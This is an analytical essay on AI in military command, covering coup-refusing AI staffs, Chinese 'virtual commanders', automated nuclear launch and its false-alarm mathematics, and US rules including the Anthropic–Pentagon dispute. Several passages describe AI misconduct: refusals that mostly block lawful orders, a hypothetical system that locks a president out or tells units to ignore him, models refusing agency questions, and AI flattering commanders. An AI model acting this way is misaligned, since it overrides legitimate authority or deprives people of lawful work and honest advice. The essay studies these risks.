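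A human staff can resist a president's order. A lawyer may say that it is illegal, a colonel may ask for it in writing, and officers may resign, call a senator or deliberately work slowly. They can't remove the president, but they can delay the plan and make it public the same day. They may also comply, as many human staffs have done with worse orders.

An obedient AI staff produces the plan, the orders to each unit and a legal justification within minutes. Claude reportedly drafted legal justifications for strikes on Iran, so that part is plausible. Nobody resigns, and the only evidence of what happened is a log that the president's own appointees may control.

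Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups. Such refusals would stop this plan, but they would also stop some lawful ones. A written order to surround the legislature to protect it from a mob would look much like an order to surround it in a coup. Suppose one order in 10,000 is unlawful, and the system refuses every unlawful order but also 1% of the lawful ones. For every 10,000 orders, it would refuse the one unlawful order and about 100 lawful ones, so about 99% of its refusals would be mistakes.

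A person therefore has to review each refusal, and the arrangement is reasonable only if they can do it quickly. When a human officer refuses an order, she leaves the president in office, and a court may later decide whether she was right. A system that declines to draft the plan and sends the order to military lawyers does something similar. If it locked the president out of the network or told army units to ignore him, it would be usurping a decision that the constitution leaves to the legislature and the courts, even if he deserved it.

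A system can also gain power over its commanders by refusing orders. Its refusal only delays a lawful order if the armed forces have kept enough planners to carry it out by hand, but if they have dismissed those planners, the refusal becomes a veto over the commander in chief, and the same veto applies wherever the model is in use.

Someone also has to write the rules about which orders the system refuses. If the supplier writes them, a company gets a say in a constitutional crisis. Wei and Shu would have the state write them, which removes the company's say but may let a president delete a rule before giving the order it prohibits. Changing these rules should probably require the consent of someone the president can't dismiss.

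### Why the Chinese Communist Party hesitates

An authoritarian ruler has to worry about who else could give orders to an army that never refuses, even though such a ruler might seem to have the most to gain from one.

Mao Zedong held that the Party commands the gun and must never let the gun command the Party. The Party still rejects the idea of a national army belonging to the state, according to the encyclopedia article *The Party commands the gun*. Its political commissars monitor officers' loyalty, a form of control designed for people. A commissar can question a general or report him, but he can't easily tell whether an engineer has changed a model. If software could move divisions, anyone who could alter it, including a foreign hacker, might gain control of the army.

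In 2024, Chen reported in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* that researchers at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang had built a "virtual commander" with supreme authority over all branches of the Chinese military, but only in computer war games. Chen wrote that the system was confined to the laboratory, that China forbids AI to lead its armed forces, and that only the Central Military Commission can mobilise them.

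The system was built to stand in for senior officers in simulations, according to Casawi's *WORLD’S FIRST AI MILITARY COMMANDER DEVELOPED AND CONFINED IN A CHINESE LAB*, a repost of the fuller article. Planners wanted to simulate their campaign plans many times and didn't have enough senior officers to play the commander. The virtual commander recalls similar situations and settles for a workable plan, as a busy human might. Its designers limited its memory so that it would forget things, and they can adjust its personality.

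*Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* (Jia, Ming and Ge, 2025) appears to describe the same project, though the catalogue dates it later than Chen's report. Its abstract presents a stand-in for a human commander in simulations and does not mention confining it. "Caged" therefore seems to be the newspaper's word for a program meant only for war games. The claim to be first is also doubtful. In September 2017, a program called Prophet 1.0 beat human teams seven games to one at a war-gaming forum at the same college, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Learning Without Fighting*.

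Later public Chinese work gives AI a more limited role. CW Pakistan reported that in March 2026, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, another Chinese military university, described an assistant for battalion headquarters that picks out the most important battlefield reports and flags missing information. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* describes a "command brain" as a distant goal, with political risk and bias among the obstacles.

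The Chinese military's official newspaper, the *People's Liberation Army Daily*, often insists that people must keep command. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of its articles for key phrases. The number of articles explicitly reserving the final decision for a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. AI coverage grew almost as fast, so these articles' share of it rose only from about 4.7% to 6.1%.

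The newspaper mostly gives a different reason from Mao's, which is that only a human commander can bear the responsibility for war. Military arguments like this one outnumber those about Party control by more than 20 to one, which weakens the simple explanation that China withholds authority from AI to protect the Party. However, Lim warns that professional language can serve political purposes in China, and a count of phrases can't show what leaders privately think.

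Xi Jinping also has reasons to rely on AI more. Investigations and purges have removed five of the six officers he appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022. American researchers whom Lim cites suggest that Chinese leaders may turn to AI decision support because they don't fully trust their own officers.

The purges could also make that support worse. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear may exaggerate his unit's readiness, and software that relies on such reports will repeat the exaggeration. Satellite and sonar data would be much less affected. At the end of 2025, the Central Military Commission issued rules against "fabricated training results", so it knows that officers do this. Lim found no article in the military newspaper that connected false reports written under political pressure with the data military AI would use. But according to the South China Morning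 Post, the military newspaper has warned that AI trained on human feedback may flatter commanders and confirm decisions they have already made.

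## Nuclear launch: the authority governments have refused machines

Software that gives commanders the answers they want would be most dangerous in a nuclear crisis, when a leader may have only minutes to decide. Nuclear launch is the hardest case for both supporters and opponents of delegating strategic decisions to machines, because it combines the best reason to delegate, the shortage of time, with the best reason not to, the consequences of a mistake.

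### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always work when a legitimate leader orders its use, and must never go off otherwise. Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma in a 1992 book on the control of American nuclear weapons. Measures that help meet one requirement usually make the other harder to meet. If a crew needs a secret code to arm a missile, nobody can fire it without permission, but the missile is useless once everyone who holds the code is dead.

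Suppose a launch requires two officers to turn keys, and each has a 90% chance of surviving an attack. Both would survive 81% of the time. If either could launch alone, the weapon would be usable 99% of the time. But if each officer also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to launch without an order, and they act independently, the chance of an unauthorised launch is 1 in 100 million when both must turn their keys and about 1 in 5,000 when either can launch alone.

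An automatic system can retaliate even if no officer survives, but whether it always does so depends on how much evidence of an attack it requires. If it launches on faint evidence, it will sometimes launch when there is no attack, but if it waits for overwhelming evidence, it may miss a real one.

### Eisenhower's permission in advance

Dwight Eisenhower accepted a greater risk of unauthorized use of nuclear weapons to make a response to an attack more certain. In 1957 he approved a policy that let certain commanders use the weapons without a new order, and by the end of 1959 they had detailed instructions. The commanders could act only if an enemy attacked the United States or its forces and there was no time, or no way, to get a decision from the president. The public did not see the documents until after the Cold War.

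In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned John F. Kennedy that under Eisenhower's predelegation, a commander who couldn't reach the president might start a nuclear war in response to a large Soviet attack. Predelegation continued anyway. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) notes that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances.

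Governments have delegated the authority to use nuclear weapons, but to people. A general who lost contact with Washington could ask staff at another headquarters what they knew, or wait ten minutes to see whether any weapons detonated. He also had a personal reason for caution, because Soviet retaliation would probably hit the city where his family lived.

### Perimeter and its officer

The Soviet Union went further in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter, often known as "Dead Hand". According to Schwartz and Horowitz's description and the recollections of former Soviet officers, it worked roughly like this:

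1. Soviet leaders switched it on, presumably in a crisis.
2. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If the sensors detected one, the system checked whether its communications link to the leadership still worked.
4. If the link was dead, the system gave launch authority to a relatively junior officer in a protected bunker.
5. If the officer chose to launch, special rockets would fly over the country and transmit the order to the surviving missiles.

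Perimeter left the last step to a human officer, though people often describe it as a doomsday machine. Schwartz and Horowitz are slightly unclear on this point. They define an automated system as one that can launch without further human intervention and cite Perimeter as a real example, but they also call it "semiautonomous" and mention the officer.

Former Soviet officers have said that the leadership considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter and rejected it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that the system was still on duty. Nobody outside Russia can confirm whether today's version keeps an officer in the launch decision, or whether the officer's training ever left him free to refuse.

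He may have had little real choice, since he would have been underground with signs of a nuclear explosion and nobody to ask. But Perimeter waited for explosions, which are much less likely to be false alarms than missiles on a screen. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, later argued that it made war less likely because a leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that someone would retaliate if the warning proved true. This is a good argument for guaranteed retaliation, but the guarantee doesn't have to come from a machine.

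### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes. Data from a simulated attack had got into the live warning system.

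On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, treated the warning as a computer error because he knew the system was new and thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had probably registered sunlight on high clouds as missile exhaust. Schwartz and Horowitz write that if Petrov had passed the warning on, Soviet leaders might have ordered retaliation immediately. His superiors might also have waited for readings from ground radars, which would have shown nothing.

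In both cases, people checked the alarm against something outside the system that had raised it. The Americans had separate sensors, and Petrov expected a nuclear war to begin with far more than five missiles. A machine can also compare separate sensors, probably faster than officers can. General AI might make Petrov's inference too, and accounts of it are certainly in the training data of today's language models. But an enemy who knew that a system treated small attacks as false alarms could begin by launching only five missiles.

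### The argument for automated retaliation

Few scholars want to automate nuclear launch. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin came close in 2019, when they wrote that the United States might need an "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". Their reasoning, which Schwartz and Horowitz summarise, has three main premises:

1. Deterrence needs certain retaliation.
2. A first strike could kill the leaders, or cut them off from their forces, before they order it.
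3. A machine can recognise an attack and respond in time.

Deterrence can work even when retaliation is uncertain. A leader who sees a 50% chance of losing ten cities faces an expected loss of five, and it is hard to think of a gain worth that.

The danger to leaders is more serious. A missile from a submarine near the coast could reach a capital in perhaps ten minutes, and Lowther and McGiffin argue that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones leave even less time. But any arrangement that outlives the leaders can address this danger, including predelegation, the letters aboard British submarines, or Perimeter's officer. Submarine crews can also wait for days before they retaliate. A state would need a machine only if an attack could remove every human it was willing to trust.

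The claim that a machine can recognise an attack depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million. A warning system never misses an attack, and gives a false alarm on one day in 100,000. In a million days, it will give about one genuine alarm and ten false ones. An alarm is therefore genuine about 9% of the time:

0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.00001) ≈ 0.09

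If an automatic launcher were connected to this system, ten out of eleven of its launches would start a war by mistake, even though the system raises a false alarm only once every 274 years on average. The table shows how this share changes with the false-alarm rate and the chance of attack. The crisis column assumes a one in 1,000 chance of attack per day.

| False-alarm rate per day | Average time between false alarms | Alarm is genuine, ordinary day | Alarm is genuine, crisis |
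|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 27 years | 1% | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 274 years | 9% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,740 years | 50% | 99.9% |

A defender of automation can reasonably argue for switching the machine on only when war looks likely, as the Soviet Union apparently meant to do. Over a 13-day crisis, a system that averages one false alarm per 100,000 days has about a 1 in 7,700 chance of launching by mistake, a risk some leaders might accept.

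However, the false-alarm rate would probably rise in a crisis, because rivals move missiles, run exercises and interfere with each other's networks. If it rose to one in 1,000 per day, half of all alarms would be false. Someone could also cause a false alarm on purpose. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in which many players who could hack a rival's nuclear command did so.

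Nobody could confirm the false-alarm rate beforehand either. By the rule of three, testers would need about 300,000 days without a false alarm, or more than 800 years, to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 100,000 per day. Simulations could shorten the wait, but because nobody has real data on a nuclear attack, developers would have to build them on assumptions, which can be badly wrong. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike, and officials fed it mostly data that fitted their fears. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, its bias contributed to the nuclear scare of 1983, when Soviet forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

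Requiring two independent systems to agree would make false alarms much rarer. If each gave a false alarm on one day in 100,000, both would do so on the same day only once in 10 billion days, and an alarm from both would almost always be genuine. But the systems have to be fully independent. In 1979 the satellites and radars worked correctly, but the false attack appeared further along in computers that fed several headquarters.

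Another remedy is to have the machine wait until it detects nuclear explosions, as Perimeter did. This would have prevented a launch in both 1979 and 1983. But waiting removes much of the speed that makes automation attractive, and an explosion doesn't show who caused it. After a terrorist attack or an accident with the state's own weapons, a machine might retaliate against an innocent country.

### Whether an automated threat is more believable

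A machine might also make nuclear threats more believable, because nobody could talk it out of launching. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, since carrying it out would probably destroy the country that made it. Thomas Schelling, the American economist who studied such threats, compared the problem to a game of chicken, in which a driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. Handing the launch decision to a computer removes the option of backing down in much the same way.

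Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft. Participants all read a vague warning first, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon. In one version humans kept control, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. Participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

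The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. Those who read the automated version put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read the human version, and the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher. Twenty per cent of the automated version's readers strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9% of the human version's readers.

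For their second experiment, in February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence that said a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. The participants, about 1,060 people, still found the automated threat more credible, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on their willingness to back down.

In October 2024 the two researchers ran the experiment on 117 members of Parliament, who read both explicit versions in random order.

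| MPs' answers | Vague warning | Explicit threat, human control | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the chance of Russian nuclear use | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to defying the threat (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Average estimate of the chance of an accidental launch | Not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs didn't find the automated threat significantly more credible, yet they were slightly less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters.

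That result is fragile. The difference in opposition was 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, and Schwartz and Horowitz tested only whether it was greater than zero. Under the more common test, which allows for an effect in either direction, the difference would probably fall just short of statistical significance. Making the threat explicit had a larger effect than automating it.

In a real crisis, a government could announce an automatic launcher it hadn't built, or secretly keep an override, but the participants did not have to consider these possibilities. The experiments also concern a threat made during an invasion, so they provide only indirect evidence about retaliation for a nuclear attack. They still suggest that a reckless leader might see some advantage in automation, although Schwartz and Horowitz stress that states should not adopt it.

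### What governments have promised

The Biden administration made the broadest American promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, committing the United States to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the information a president receives. But the review didn't explain which actions count as critical, and a later president can replace it.

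On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was China's most prominent commitment on the subject, but it was narrower than the one in the American review because it covered only that decision. It did not define control or include a way to check compliance.

The NDAA for 2025, which became law the following month, declared it American policy that AI should not weaken the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. This declaration is weaker than a ban, and the principle protects the steps after the president decides more clearly than the advice beforehand. In June 2026 a Senate committee proposed a ban on using AI for a launch decision, but the proposal left out nuclear targeting, according to Arms Control Today.

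Britain and France have made similar commitments. India told a UN committee on 19 October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

Russia has made no comparable public pledge about AI. Under its published nuclear doctrine, only the president can decide to use nuclear weapons. This seems to exclude a machine, although the doctrine does not mention one. At the United Nations, Russia has mostly tried to keep military AI off the agenda. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. The Russian technology site CNews reported that the resolution expressly excludes military uses.

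### How the nuclear powers voted

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted on AI in nuclear command for the first time. The resolution, which passed 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the systems states use to command and communicate with their nuclear forces, whether or not those systems use AI. The opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that every nuclear weapons state opposed the resolution or abstained.

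Three governments that had promised human control therefore voted against a resolution demanding it. Their votes don't quite contradict their promises, because the resolution covers whole command and communications systems, whereas most national pledges concern the decision to launch. The resolution also presents the total elimination of nuclear weapons as a future goal, which the nuclear powers have no immediate plans to carry out. Still, General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, so a yes vote would have had few consequences for them. Their refusal suggests that they want to decide for themselves how far their promises go.

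At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of weapons, and warned about AI in both early warning and command. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

### What a ban on launch decisions leaves open

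Suppose a president learns that missiles will arrive in twelve minutes. Software has combined the satellite and radar data, reported an attack with 97% confidence, chosen targets for three possible responses and recommended one. If the president approves the recommendation, the government has still kept the promise that Biden and Xi made, because a human made the decision.

If the president always says yes, he or she has in effect delegated the decision to the software, and false alarms would lead to nuclear strikes as often as they would with an automatic launcher. The 97% figure could also mislead. If it means that the software recognises 97% of real attacks, the chance that this alarm is genuine might still be 9% or less on an ordinary day.

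Banning AI from warning and advice altogether could make matters worse. Schwartz and Horowitz report that some scholars think AI could reduce false alarms and detect attacks earlier, giving leaders longer to think. Governments could make a more useful promise without giving up better sensors. It would require evidence from a second source that shares no software with the first, and an officer with access to the original sensor data who is free to report that the machine is wrong.

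None of the existing promises includes a way to verify compliance. Inspectors under past American and Russian treaties could count missiles and warheads, but no nuclear power would let a rival examine the software in its command system, because finding a flaw could help the rival disable the system. Even if a government allowed an inspection, it could change the software the next day.

The pledges have some value because leaders have selfish reasons to keep them. A president who lets a machine decide whether to launch loses control of the most important decision of the presidency. That motive is weakest in leaders who expect to die in a first strike, and they are also the most tempted by the argument for automatic retaliation.

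### The US–China dialogue

After Xi's visit to the United States in September 2026, the two governments announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and expected the next round by November, while China's State Council called them the "AI Dialogue" and expected it in November, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover, or what information the two sides would share.

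By 11 November the public results were still modest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue now existed and the two countries were setting up the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. This plan for cooperation adds nothing binding to what Biden and Xi said about nuclear weapons in 2024.

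Before the channel can help, both governments would have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, according to Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He said they would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

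If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese warning system without anyone in Washington intending it, a call to Beijing could prevent a disaster. But China would have to believe the caller, and a government that had ordered the break-in would also say it was an accident. If the United States regularly reported minor incidents that China could check against its own records, China would have some reason to believe it about a major one.

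### Wider talks on military AI

Talks among larger groups of states have moved slowly, and the United States has become less supportive. In 2024 only Russia and North Korea opposed a resolution on military AI in committee, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later the United States, Israel and Burundi joined them in voting against its successor, which the General Assembly adopted by 167 votes to 5. That resolution led to a first informal exchange in Geneva in June 2026, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). States discuss autonomous weapons separately, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus. At its review conference in November 2026 nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia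 and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The members instead gave experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. Even a binding agreement in 2028 would probably not cover nuclear command, because the convention deals with conventional weapons.

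## Rules inside defence ministries and in their contracts

No treaty on military AI is in force, so the day-to-day limits come from defence ministries' own rules and from the terms suppliers put in their contracts. A ministry can adopt a rule of its own in weeks, without a vote, and can usually drop it just as easily.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the best-known rule of this kind. It requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each attack, though people often say it does.

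The directive doesn't define "appropriate". A commander might exercise judgement by approving every shot, or by deciding where and for how long a weapon may pick its own targets. Some vagueness makes sense, because a gun that stops incoming missiles needs different supervision from a drone that hunts tanks. But the vagueness also lets the department judge whether its own supervision was good enough.

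Suppose the Army wants a drone that searches an area for enemy tanks and attacks them by itself. The project would go through four steps:

1. Before formal development, three officials have to approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check, among other things, that the drone will break off or ask for instructions if it can't finish within the time and area its operators intended.
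2. The Army tests the drone in realistic conditions, including against an enemy that adapts.
3. Before the drone enters service, three officials have to approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. They check the test results, the training of operators and a legal review.
4. If the Army later makes substantial changes to the drone's algorithms, targets or operating environment, it has to get both approvals again.

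Two of the three reviewers are civilians at each review, and any one reviewer can stop the project, which is a serious check on a new weapon. The safety standard is looser, because the directive's glossary requires only that unintended attacks stay at "acceptable levels" and sets no number.

Many weapons are exempt from the senior review. The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by firing at objects such as incoming missiles. They also cover non-lethal devices, such as jammers, that act only against equipment. In cases of "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review, and the directive sets no time limit on the waiver.

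The 2023 version is 24 pages long, up from 15, and adds a flowchart and a working group, but experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that it imposed no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the risks of these weapons.

### Why a campaign plan falls outside it

The directive applies only to weapon systems, and it also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and mines. The table shows how the directive's rules apply to six kinds of system.

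| System | Does the directive apply? | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself | Yes | Yes |
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles under supervision | Yes | No |
| Missile that homes in on a target an operator chose | Yes | No |
| Software that ranks targets for an operator to choose from | Only as part of a weapon system | No |
| Program that attacks enemy networks by itself | No | No |
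| AI that drafts a campaign plan | No | No |

An AI that drafts a campaign or recommends when to start one therefore needs less approval than a single type of drone, although a bad recommendation could lead to far more deaths. If the plan relies on autonomous weapons, senior officials must have approved the weapons, but they need not have approved the AI that drafted the plan.

The directive excludes cyber systems, so it would not cover Ashley Deeks's example of one that retaliates by itself, even if that system started a conflict. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, said other rules govern cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

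The ethical principles that the department adopted in 2020 do cover planning software. Under these principles, people remain responsible for how they use AI, and engineers must build systems that operators can switch off if the software behaves in unintended ways. But the principles don't require three senior officials to examine a planner before a headquarters starts using it.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that runs a kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. That could bring Maven, and perhaps some of the agents in Hegseth's Agent Network, under the directive. The directive would probably still not cover a system that advises a president on whether to fight, because that decision comes before anyone starts looking for targets.

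### The missing revision

In May 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the directive needed updating. On 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The new version must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command".

The deadline passed on 3 September, but no revised directive seems to have appeared by early December, leaving the 2023 text in force. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine combat veteran, asked Hegseth how the update would preserve protections against the risks of autonomous weapons and AI targeting advice, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker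 questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In his letter, Gallego (2026) also asked whether the group developing the Pentagon's drones had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

A yearly review is reasonable for a technology that changes this fast, but it also gives each defence secretary a regular chance to loosen the rules. Small changes in definitions could matter more than changes in the famous phrase. For example, if officials reclassified the tank-hunting drone as semi-autonomous, it would no longer need senior review.

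### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

Joe Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, of October 2024, covered AI much more broadly. It told military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, but the framework that came with it also listed uses they had to avoid altogether. Among other things, they could not use AI to:

- track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights
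- infer someone's religion or political identity from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people
- remove humans from actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

This list came closer than Directive 3000.09 to limiting strategic advice, because its nuclear rule was as broad as the promise in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

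NSPM-11 rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. Congress's own declaration on nuclear decisions, in the NDAA for 2025, remains in force because a president can't repeal a statute.

Trump's memorandum replaces the list with a general clause against using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Most of the surveillance it bans was already forbidden. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accused the administration of paying lip service to civil liberties. Trump also gave officials 90 days to write a new policy on AI in national security systems and ordered a classified annex. Either could restore some of the old prohibitions, but the public can't read the annex.

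NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals" through which people exercise authority. Read literally, this excludes software from the chain. But the definition comes with no specific ban or penalty, and a commander who approves everything a machine recommends would still satisfy it.

### A board that can waive requirements

Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy for the Department of War had already made internal rules easier to set aside. As part of his push for speed, he used it to direct Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive any requirement not set by statute.

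Directive 3000.09 is such a requirement. The strategy doesn't list it as a barrier, and department lawyers could argue that the directive's own waiver procedure takes priority. That procedure requires an urgent military need and the deputy secretary's agreement. The published strategy sets no test for the board's waivers and doesn't require the board to disclose them. The official who sets up the board is also one of the three who must approve an autonomous weapon before development, and so could in principle help to remove a review they are responsible for.

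There is a good case for some kind of waiver board. A rule that makes a unit wait a year for permission to move harmless data between networks should probably be dropped. But the board's power is too broad because it covers safety reviews as well as paperwork. Congress could stop the board from waiving the directive by making it law, which a Senate bill would partly do.

### What the September order and accord add

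Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026 mainly requires the Department of Defense to call AI "super intelligence". The accord he signed that day with six technology companies is voluntary and covers the companies' own controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Nothing made public in either document limits what the armed forces may do with AI. Anthropic signed the accord four days after a court upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude the company from defence contracts.

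### Britain's broader rule

Britain's Ministry of Defence published a rule on AI, Joint Service Publication 936, in November 2024. It applies to all AI in defence, including planning software and other systems that aren't part of a weapon. Project teams must assess ethical risks, and the main defence organisations must name a senior officer responsible for how they use AI.

In Britain, a tool that drafts campaign plans would therefore get an ethical assessment that the US Directive 3000.09 doesn't require. But Britain's standard for weapons, "context-appropriate human involvement", is about as vague as the American one. JSP 936 is also an internal ministry rule, so a later defence secretary could rewrite it without asking Parliament.

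### The two uses Anthropic refused

Suppliers can also set limits, and in January Hegseth tried to end that practice. His strategy called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's Claude had been part of American military operations since 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. The company argued in court that Claude was not ready for safe use in either role, according to the judge's summary in *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. This claim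 is partly technical, and better models could one day make it untrue.

The department objected that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said military authority belongs to the commander in chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to the Chinese state outlet CGTN (2026). Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that commanders can't base plans on a critical tool if its maker reserves control over how they use it.

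On 27 February 2026 Trump and Hegseth announced that they were cutting Anthropic off. Over the next few days they labelled it a supply-chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business. This account comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Neither man cited a law in the announcements, according to Willkie's *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

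When the war with Iran began the next day, American forces were using Claude inside Maven, although the defence secretary had just called the model a risk to national security.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth based the designation on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts (Anthropic, 2026). One law, section 3252 of title 10, covers the risk that an adversary will compromise a sensitive system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), covers interference by "any person" (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*).

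| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation | 8 April: left it in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: struck it down | 25 September: upheld it, 2–1 |
| Reason | The law requires a hostile motive, and the government was punishing speech | A supplier can be a risk without hostile intent |

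Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, called the administrative record behind the government's actions "slim". She found that the designation violated the statute and was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements about AI, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The judges in Washington asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence they relied on. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

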